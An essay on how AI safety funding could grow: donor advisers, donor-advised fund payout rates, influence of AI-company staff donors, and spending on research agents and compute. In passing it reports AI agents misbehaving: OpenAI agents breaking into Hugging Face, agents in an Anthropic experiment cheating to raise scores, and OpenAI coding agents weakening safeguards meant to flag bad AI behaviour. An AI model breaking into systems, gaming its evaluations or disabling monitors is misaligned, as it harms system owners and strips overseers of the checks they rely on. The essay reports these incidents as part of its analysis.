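NIH got into difficulty after growing by only 12% a year. AI safety is now growing much faster, and Coefficient Giving has roughly tripled its safety grants in a year. But AI safety may be able to sustain faster growth than NIH could. NIH already supported most American biomedical scientists and could not double their number by recruiting from neighboring fields, whereas AI safety can still recruit from the much larger AI industry. Universities also add permanent posts slowly, while a nonprofit that has a capable 28-year-old can promote them to run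 a team next month.

NIH had to spend on a yearly budget schedule, while Scott's recipients could decide how fast to spend. That difference may matter more than the percentage increase in funding. A charity with five years to spend can wait for the right candidate, but an agency that must commit its money by September will fund the best proposals it has by then. Donors could therefore avoid some of the harm of a large increase, without giving less, by letting recipients carry money forward. Front-loading, by contrast, means asking recipients to spend quickly.

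A donor who thinks the decisive years are close will not want grants to last until 2033. Scott's approach avoids waste partly by delaying work. The delay does little harm at medical or social charities, but a safety group that still has 40% of its money when powerful AI arrives has waited too long to spend it.

### The fall after the rise

When NIH's budget stopped growing, applicants' chances of getting a grant fell by about a third, even though the budget never collapsed. AI safety might likewise run into trouble after a surge because donors keep giving the same amount every year, rather than because they leave.

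Suppose the field has 1,400 people, grows by 25% in a year and loses a tenth of its people each year. It needs 490 newcomers that year. If growth then stops, the field has 1,750 people and needs only 175 newcomers the following year, a fall of 64%, even if no organisation loses its grant. This would affect fellowships first, then students who had chosen their degrees because the field was hiring. The drop would be larger if growth had been faster.

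Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each research grant and requiring universities to keep it in a stabilisation fund, which would support researchers when budgets level off. They admit that nobody can say how well it would work. If AI safety funders set aside 10% of $1 billion in grants each year for three years, they would have $300 million, enough to cover a 15% fall in grants for two years. This would leave $100 million less for research in each of those three years, unless donors added the money on top. The fund should hold its reserve in cash or bonds, not in AI company shares.

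## Whether donor advisers would get more of the money to good uses

A charity can pace its growth sensibly only once a donor has chosen to fund it. Most of the new donors have demanding jobs at AI companies, and few have ever given away millions of dollars. A donor adviser helps them decide what to support and does much of the work of making the grants. The job overlaps with a grantmaker's, but an adviser may also have to help the donor set priorities, which a funder that employs grantmakers has usually settled already.

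### From first conversation to finished grant

Longview Philanthropy has advised large donors since 2018 and offers its fullest service to people who give more than $1 million a year. It finds out what the donor cares about and already knows, then arranges briefings and introductions to experts and other philanthropists. It also recommends grants and checks the organisations that would receive them. If the donor agrees to a grant, Longview helps with the paperwork and later assesses what the money achieved.

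People who already understand the subject can skip most of this. Anyone giving over $100,000 a year to AI safety can have an introductory call with Longview, see its best current grant ideas and join a private fund that pools several donors' money.

Coefficient Giving's partnerships team also advises people who give at least $250,000 a year to AI safety, and doesn't charge for it. Co-founder Cari Tuna explained the reasoning in a Stanford PACS interview, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. When she and Dustin Moskovitz began giving, most people told them to follow their passions, which didn't get them very far. They helped build a research organisation instead, and she finds that many donors today would rather not start from scratch.

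| Adviser | Staff | Money directed |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's partnerships team | About 12 | Over $250 million in 2025, across all causes |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 on AI safety | Over $60 million in 2025, perhaps $350 million in 2026 |
| Counterfactual Capital | Just starting | No published figure |

Coefficient Giving's partnerships team grew from two people to ten during 2025, according to the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A later job notice, *Managing Director, Philanthropic Advisory*, sets a goal of more than $1 billion a year from donors other than Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation). The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 figure more roughly, by doubling the rise in Longview's published total over the first half of the year.

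Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta announced their service, Counterfactual Capital, in April. Kim, a Stanford student on a gap year, described it in a forum profile as early-stage and focused on neglected areas of AI safety. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs, already makes grants in the field, including $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard where policymakers can compare AI safety test results. A funder that needs to give away $30 million per employee may never get round to a grant that small.

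### How long money stays in donor-advised funds

People who want more advisers often warn that the new wealth will otherwise sit in donor-advised funds. They point out that over a third of accounts make no grant in a given year. Defenders of these funds reply that the accounts pay out 20% to 25% of their money annually, far more than the roughly 5% that American law requires of private foundations.

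The DAF Research Collaborative's *The National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (2024) examined 57,539 accounts between 2014 and 2022. In an average year, 37% of them made no grant. The median account paid out 9% a year and the mean was 18%. These figures are compatible because some accounts pay out much more than the rest. For example, if four of ten $100,000 accounts give nothing, four give 10% and two give 80%, then 40% of the accounts are idle and the median payout is 10%, but the ten together pay out 20%.

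The inactive accounts also hold a disproportionately small share of the money. Over three years, 29% of accounts below $10,000 made no grants, compared with 9% of those above $10 million. Almost half of the inactive accounts had opened in 2020 or later, so many of their owners may not have started making grants yet.

Some of the difference comes from the formula for the payout rate. *The Annual DAF Report 2025* (Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues, 2025), as quoted in TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context*, reports $64.9 billion in grants in fiscal 2024 and a payout rate of 25.3%. It divides grants by the roughly $256 billion that the accounts held at the start of the year. The National Study's formula adds the year's contributions to the denominator, and including 2024's $89.6 billion lowers the rate to about 19%.

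A donor who expects powerful AI within a few years should care more about how long a gift stays in an account before it is granted. Two-thirds of accounts made no grant in the year they opened. By the third year after opening, 54% had granted more than half of the original gift, and by the eighth year 58% had granted all of it. If accounts that open in 2027 follow the same pattern, nearly half will still have at least half of their first gift left to grant in 2030.

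Anthropic's founders could be slower still, because the largest accounts tend to pay out a smaller share of their assets. In the National Study, the largest 1% of accounts held 60% of the assets but made 51% of the grants. The gap was much bigger in an earlier study of Michigan community foundations, where accounts above about $500,000 paid out 4.6% in 2020 and the smallest paid out 46.3%, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Some of Michigan's large accounts may have been endowments, which typically limit grants to between 4% and 6% of assets a year.

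Neither study is much of a guide to an account worth billions. The organisations that supplied the National Study's data withheld about 63 accounts, most of them above $100 million, to protect donors' anonymity. Axios' *The good news about closed DAF accounts* (2024) argued that worry about money sitting unspent might be overblown, because the usual figures leave out accounts that donors have emptied and closed. Including them raised the average payout rate by about five percentage points. That is reassuring about ordinary accounts, but a founder with $16 billion to give away is unlikely to empty an account soon.

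### Whether advice speeds up giving or improves it

Coefficient Giving's job notice *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships* says the adviser will get money to the best opportunities faster than it would otherwise arrive, but cites no evidence that advisers do this. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing advised donors with similar unadvised ones. The sums in the table can't show whether advisers make a difference, because people who seek advice already want to give, and some would have made the same grants alone.

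Advisers could plausibly help donors who are undecided or busy. Danielle Vance-McMullen, who co-led the National Study, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that donors often spend the first year working out what to do with the account. They have already received their tax deduction, so they no longer have to decide by the end of the year. But a lack of advice isn't what holds back donors who are deliberately waiting, perhaps because they expect Anthropic's shares to rise or want to spend the money during a later crisis.

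Advisers could test fairly cheaply whether their help leads donors to give more, and to better uses. If several had more interested donors than they could serve, they could choose at random whom to help first, then compare how much the helped and waiting donors had granted a year later. Independent experts could rate the grants without knowing which donors had received help. The advisers would have to pool their records, because Coefficient Giving, for example, works with only about two dozen donors on AI and biological risks, too few for a reliable comparison.

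Advice can be worth its cost even if it improves giving only slightly. The senior adviser's post pays about $320,000. If the full cost is $400,000 a year and the adviser influences $20 million of giving, about the average for Coefficient Giving's team, the advice needs to make that money 2% more useful to cover its cost.

Advisers could also make the money less useful. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz advises donors to rely on what they know personally and to prioritise good projects that large funders would struggle to assess. An Anthropic researcher may know that a former colleague is excellent before any adviser has heard of that person. If the adviser steers the researcher towards a standard list, the field loses the benefit of that knowledge.

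### One large funder and several advisers

In early 2025, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Many groups got about 80% of their budgets from it.

The funder bulletin's figures imply that Coefficient Giving provided almost three-quarters of the AI safety grant money the bulletin tracked in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026. Todd used a different method, so comparing his estimate with the bulletin's can't show whether the share rose. The expected fall in 2026 depends mostly on extrapolations of $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. If Longview gave $60 million again and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, Coefficient Giving's share would be about 80%.

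When one funder is that large, a group it can't or won't support has few other sources of money. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it cannot pay for political campaigns and can do little for lobbying groups. Reputation also affects what it funds. Todd reported that it had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems could be sentient, and several organisations linked to the rationalist community, a movement concerned with clear reasoning. Many think tanks outside the United States were also wary of appearing to depend on an American funder.

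Coefficient Giving wants more independent funders. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting technical research while Coefficient Giving was slow to do so. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded the fund.

A second adviser makes it more likely that someone will recognise a good project. If two independent advisers would each recognise it 60% of the time, at least one will do so 84% of the time. But if each would mistakenly recommend a harmful project 10% of the time, adding the second adviser also raises the chance of a mistaken recommendation from 10% to 19%. More advisers are therefore most useful for projects that would only waste money if they failed. If a project might do serious damage, such as by publishing dangerous research, the advisers should at least discuss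 it with each other before anyone funds it.

These figures are based on the assumption that advisers judge independently, but advisers in AI safety often know each other well. Coefficient Giving refers donors to Longview's funds, and Kim planned to spend the summer at MATS with a mentor from Longview. A new adviser with the same friends and the same view of the risks adds staff time, which the field needs, but may not find many projects that the others would have missed.

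### Grants two to five times as good

Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the least valuable grants Good Ventures still makes. If so, $100,000 from an outside donor can do as much good as another $200,000 to $500,000 from Good Ventures.

Some of the advantage comes from funding good projects that Good Ventures has declined, such as those of certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Some also comes from funding organisations that won't take more than a set share of their income from one source. If that share is half, each outside dollar lets the organisation accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

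Good Ventures could have spent that second dollar on its marginal grant, so only the gain over that grant counts. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 in the marginal grant and v at the organisation. The outside dollar adds v, and moving the Good Ventures dollar adds v − 1, for a total of 2v − 1. If the organisation is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, the outside donor's dollar therefore does twice as much good as a dollar in that grant. If the organisation is three times as good, the dollar does five times as much. If the organisation is only as good as the marginal grant, the matching adds nothing.

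So the claim is believable even if Good Ventures has overlooked nothing extraordinary. But Coefficient Giving has published no list of grants or calculations behind it, and was trying to attract donors when it made the claim. Longview, which also wants to attract clients, similarly says that gifts filling such gaps can be several times more valuable.

The multiple will change as funding grows. Coefficient Giving expects its AI grants to more than double in 2026. If that makes its marginal grant 20% less valuable, a grant that was twice as good as the marginal one will become 2.5 times as good without improving. Something like this has happened in global health, where Coefficient Giving and GiveWell both lowered their funding thresholds around the time of a $1 billion gift in July, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*. Outside donors will lower the multiple by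 filling the best gaps first. An estimate for about 20 donors in 2025 therefore probably won't hold for $3.7 billion a year.

How much a grant helps also depends on who the donor is. Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from having right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. A group that wants to show its independence from AI companies gains much less from an Anthropic employee's money, and may have to refuse it.

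### Influence over the groups that watch AI companies

Critics fear that donations from AI company staff will change what the field works on, even if no donor makes a demand. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expected groups that run safety tests, research alignment or draft workable rules to do well. It expected little for PauseAI or for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the most dangerous AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of denying her group funding to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

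The worry is strongest for groups that might assess Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside review and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews. A reviewer that gets half its budget from Anthropic shareholders could soften a conclusion or choose a safer topic without being dishonest.

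One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed some ways to test this fear. If it is right, wealth from Anthropic will supply more than 40% of the field's nonprofit funding within five years, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. By the estimates used earlier, new AI wealth of all kinds would supply about two-thirds of the field's money in the high case but only 18% in the low case. Slower growth among the groups calling for limits would be harder to interpret, since donors might also think their plans are bad.

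METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. This rule would still allow gifts from many ordinary employees, though METR told the publication Transformer that it had been stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff.

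Not all Anthropic employees want a lightly regulated industry. By March, employees had given $401,250 to campaigns for four politicians who favour AI safety rules. The donations are decent evidence of the views of those who gave, but the politicians want regulation that Anthropic can accept, so the donations are little evidence of whether they would support a halt.

Philanthropy has already paid for scrutiny of one AI company. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The grant came from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." The episode shows that a grant-funded group can investigate an AI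 company, but an investigation of Anthropic funded by Anthropic employees would be a better test of the critics' fear.

Outsiders may struggle to see who funds an assessor, because organisations that run donor-advised funds don't have to name their major donors and report grants only in total, not by account. An assessor that wants public trust could publish and cap the share of its income that comes from AI company staff. Donors could help by committing several years of funding at once with no conditions, which would make it harder for them to punish an unwelcome finding.

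### Why the match favours charities

Anthropic's matching scheme gives employees another reason not to fund advocacy. The company matches gifts to charities but not to lobbying groups. Early employees get a three-for-one match, so $1 million of shares given to a research charity becomes $4 million. A lobbying group would have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. For newer staff, who get a one-for-one match, it would have to do more than twice as much. Tax deductions widen the gap, because gifts to charity are deductible and gifts to lobbying groups generally are not.

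Matched money can support some political work, since American charities may do a limited amount of lobbying. Research by Brian Mittendorf and Helen Flannery, quoted by TaxProf Blog, found that nearly 6% of the money leaving donor-advised funds goes to charities that lobby or have a politically active sister organisation, compared with 3.6% of money from other sources. But a group whose main activity is lobbying can expect little matched money. Donors whose gifts wouldn't be matched anyway can do more good by funding such groups and leaving research charities to Anthropic's staff. An adviser who works with both kinds of donor is well placed to arrange this.

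### Approaching the donors

Some charities have tried to bypass advisers by writing to AI company staff. One philanthropic adviser says employees have told him they get up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. At five minutes each, answering 20 a week would take almost 90 hours a year. Each message takes the sender almost no effort, but together they make donors defensive and good proposals harder to find.

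He advises charities not to write to these people cold. He thinks charities should instead earn high ratings from evaluators that AI company staff already trust, and prepare a costed plan for using two or three times as much money next year. Such a plan would help a safety group whoever funds it.

A fundraiser pointed out in reply that the adviser earns his living as an intermediary. She had won support from donors by approaching them without an introduction, and she objected that his advice leaves newcomers dependent on existing gatekeepers. Both may be right, because a careful letter to one donor with a known interest is very different from a message to every address a charity can guess. But if most donors stop reading their mail, even the careful letter will fail, and groups outside the established networks will depend on advisers to find them. Advisers could make these groups easier to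 find by taking applications from anyone and publishing what they look for.

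## Whether AI agents and computing power could take up the money

Safety groups have usually turned money into research by hiring people. AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing code and running experiments with little supervision, may change that, because a group can buy more of their work the same day it decides to.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents used in its own research finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that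 runs finished models. Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better agents.

In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than twice the $250,000 that Ransohoff's figures imply it costs to employ someone. If all of the estimated 1,400 people in AI safety used agents at that rate, they would spend about $840 million a year. That is more than double the low estimate of new AI safety money ($400 million) and almost a quarter of the high one ($3.7 billion).

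Even $840 million may be too low, because it assumes everyone spends the median amount, and the heaviest users spend far more. A researcher at OpenAI's 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. If the safety field had the same spread, its top 140 users would spend at least $805 million a year, and the 560 people between them and the median would spend at least another $336 million.

Agents would also shorten the time needed to staff the field. In the most demanding case above, the field needed 14,800 more people and 11 years to add them. If each person also used $600,000 worth of agents a year, agents for the existing staff would take up $840 million. The remaining $2.86 billion would pay for about 3,400 more people and their agents, and the field could add that many people in five and a half years.

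These sums depend on safety groups working like OpenAI, and most don't. OpenAI's researchers have huge computing clusters to run the experiments that agents write, while a safety group would have to rent the machines as well as pay for the agents. Many of the 1,400 people work on policy, or at AI companies that already pay for their agents. If only 500 were technical researchers who rely on grants, the total would be $300 million.

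Heavy use doesn't prove the work is valuable. OpenAI cautioned that spending can rise because researchers switch to more expensive models. In interviews, its staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

The daily figure also changes very quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) put the median at just over $600 a day in mid-August. At that rate, the safety field would have spent $210 million a year instead of $840 million. The figure quadrupled in about two months, and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that recent growth had been about that fast. A donor can't plan a 2028 budget from a number that changes this quickly, especially as the price of the same work may fall.

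### What automated safety research has achieved

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on a real safety problem, how a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

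The agents' best method also worked on mathematics problems, where it scored 0.94, but less well on coding, where it scored 0.47. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that one of the leading methods improved Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected that they had adapted the method badly. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher.

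In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on a wider range of problems. The agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For seven of the ten, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model charges, while the people were paid $150 an hour.

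The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because their score was the best of about 150 attempts, while each person had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. Both projects also came out of Anthropic, which sells the models the agents used. Still, the improvements held up on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents had done more than learn to pass one test.

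The low cost of this research makes it harder to spend a lot of money on it. In *There should be USD100M grants to automate AI safety*, a member of Apollo Research urges funders to encourage projects that could each spend $100 million or more on computing and AI labour. At $18,000 each, $100 million would pay for over 5,500 projects like Anthropic's first one. If a senior researcher needed a week per project to choose the problem, build a reliable test and check the result, a group with 20 senior researchers would take about six years to get through them. Larger experiments would use the money faster, and the disappointing result on Claude Sonnet 4 is a good reason to run some.

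### Grants of computing power

Existing computing grants are much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners run the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. In 2025 the fund made grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the Institute can add cloud computing and AI model credits. The news site DIGIT reported at the launch that up to £5 million in cloud credits would be available.

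Some programmes give individual researchers computing budgets that are generous by academic standards but small compared with what OpenAI's own researchers use. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* reports that Anthropic's safety fellows get about $15,000 of computing a month, nearly as much as their stipend. OpenAI's median researcher uses about $50,000 of agents a month. Granted AI also lists an OpenAI programme that gives outside researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which would cover less than half a working day at that rate. The programme reviews applications only once every three months.

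A donor could enlarge such grants quickly, since the recipients need no new staff to use them. AI companies could do so at lower cost, because a dollar of credit probably costs them less than a dollar to provide. But a group that relies on credits from a company it may need to criticise is in much the same position as one that relies on donations from the company's staff.

Donors can usually buy computing power later, but Foresight Institute argues in *Local Compute*, a call for proposals, that rented computing is becoming more expensive, may not always be available and creates security problems. It therefore wants to fund machines that researchers control. If Foresight is right, a shared cluster bought this winter would count as capacity spending, although its chips will be outdated within a few years.

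### If agents replace junior researchers

Beginners in safety research spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, which agents now do cheaply. If a donor pays to train a hundred beginners, agents may offer the same skills for a few dollars an hour by the time the training ends. The donor could instead spend the money on agents' work immediately, without needing mentors or offices.

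Some evidence suggests that AI agents and computing power could take up the money. Chen and colleagues gave 30 groups of agents human ideas to start from, and these groups did no better than groups that chose their own direction. In OpenAI's survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical.

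Agents may also relieve the shortage of mentors. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. If fellows at a programme like MATS also took their routine questions to agents, each mentor might be able to supervise more fellows.

### If judgement stays scarce

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours: 20 to choose the problem, 60 to write code and run experiments, and 20 to check the results. If agents cut the 60 hours to 6, the project takes 46 hours and the researcher can do 2.2 times as many projects in the same time. But if checking then takes twice as long, the project takes 66 hours and that falls to 1.5 times as many. Even if the agents did their part instantly and checking took no longer than before, the researcher could do only 2.5 times as many, because choosing and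 checking would still take 40 hours.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people remain pivotal in directing research agents, especially in choosing ideas. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies set different tasks. *Aligning Autoresearch* involved creating new tests for AI models, while Chen's agents tried to improve their scores on tests that people had already chosen. People may therefore add the most when they decide what to measure. Wen and colleagues likewise think the main difficulty in safety research is getting from ideas to well-designed tests. Agents can't yet take over checking each other's work either, since those in *Aligning Autoresearch* were not good enough at finding where other agents had cheated.

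*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking agents' work could get harder. Researchers can't safely release a powerful AI system to see whether it does harm, so they have to infer its behaviour from indirect tests, and people often make such inferences badly. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Copies of one model also share training and data, so ten agents that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

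Mathematics is easier to check than most safety research, but checking it still takes work. OpenAI released a set of AI-written results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. A safety result with a comparable mistake might look convincing for much longer.

OpenAI's staffing also suggests that agents haven't removed the need for people. Its researchers' contributions to safety work rose by 77% between January and September. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI linked the rise partly to new hires and staff who moved from other work.

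If judgement stays scarce, senior researchers and managers become more valuable, because each can direct much more work. Training programmes would need to teach fellows to design tests and find errors in agents' research. But today's senior researchers developed their judgement partly by doing the work that agents are taking over. Groups that stop hiring beginners will save money but may later have nobody to promote to senior roles.

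### AI tools for choosing grants

Agents could also help with the shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient Giving once gave FAR.AI $12 million to grant to other researchers. FAR.AI explained on its *Grantmaking* page that "limited evaluation capacity" meant it could consider only people nominated by trusted experts. A model that sorted applications might have let FAR.AI accept applications from anyone. MATS already uses a language model this way, though mentors still rank the finalists.

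Suppose an investigation takes 40 hours, and AI tools reduce the reading and drafting from 24 hours to 6. The investigation then takes 22 hours, so a grantmaker can investigate almost twice as many proposals. In the earlier high case, the field would need about 115 grantmakers instead of 210. The other 16 hours would be harder to reduce because they include conversations with the applicant's former colleagues, who may say things by phone that they wouldn't put in writing.

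No funder appears to have published a comparison of grant decisions made with and without AI tools. A funder could run a model on several hundred old applications and count how many successful projects it would have rejected. The applications would have to be recent and private, because otherwise the model's training data might include how the projects turned out.

The tools would also create risks. Applicants could learn what the model rewards and write for it, much as the agents in Anthropic's experiment found ways to raise their scores. If several funders used the same model, they could all reject an unusual proposal that it misjudged. It would be safer to start by letting the model approve small renewals for familiar groups, or flag neglected proposals for a person to read, while leaving rejections to people.

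### Capacity that may arrive too late

Slow capacity building can fail because AI transforms the world before the new people are ready, or because agents learn to do their jobs first. The table combines these risks into a fixed chance each year that the capacity becomes useless, and compares capacity that is ready in six months with capacity that takes three years.

| Chance of losing its use each year | Still useful after six months | Still useful after three years | How much better the slow option must be |
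|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 73% | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 89% | 51% | 1.7 times |
| 40% | 77% | 22% | 3.6 times |

A donor who puts the chance at 10% can still reasonably pay for a three-year programme, because the programme only has to be slightly better than the quick alternative. At 40%, very few programmes would be good enough.

The right percentage depends on the job. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is also the earliest that a MATS fellow who starts next summer and stays for the extension would finish. OpenAI may miss that date, but by its own measurements it met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Someone learning only to run standard experiments therefore has a high chance of being replaced. Someone training to become a mentor is less likely to be replaced but may not be ready until 2030, which is too late if the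 decisive period comes before then.

*We need unhobbled donors*, an essay written before the November 2026 elections, argues that a dollar spent in 2026 can achieve things that a dollar spent in 2028 cannot. That is a good argument for giving now, but it favours projects that can start immediately over training that produces results in 2029.

A group can quickly build the capacity to use agents well. OpenAI's median researcher used them only modestly in January 2026 but every day by mid-August. A safety group might make the same change in well under a year if a donor paid for the credits and for an engineer to set the agents up securely. Secure setup would take substantial work, since in October OpenAI disclosed that two of its own coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.
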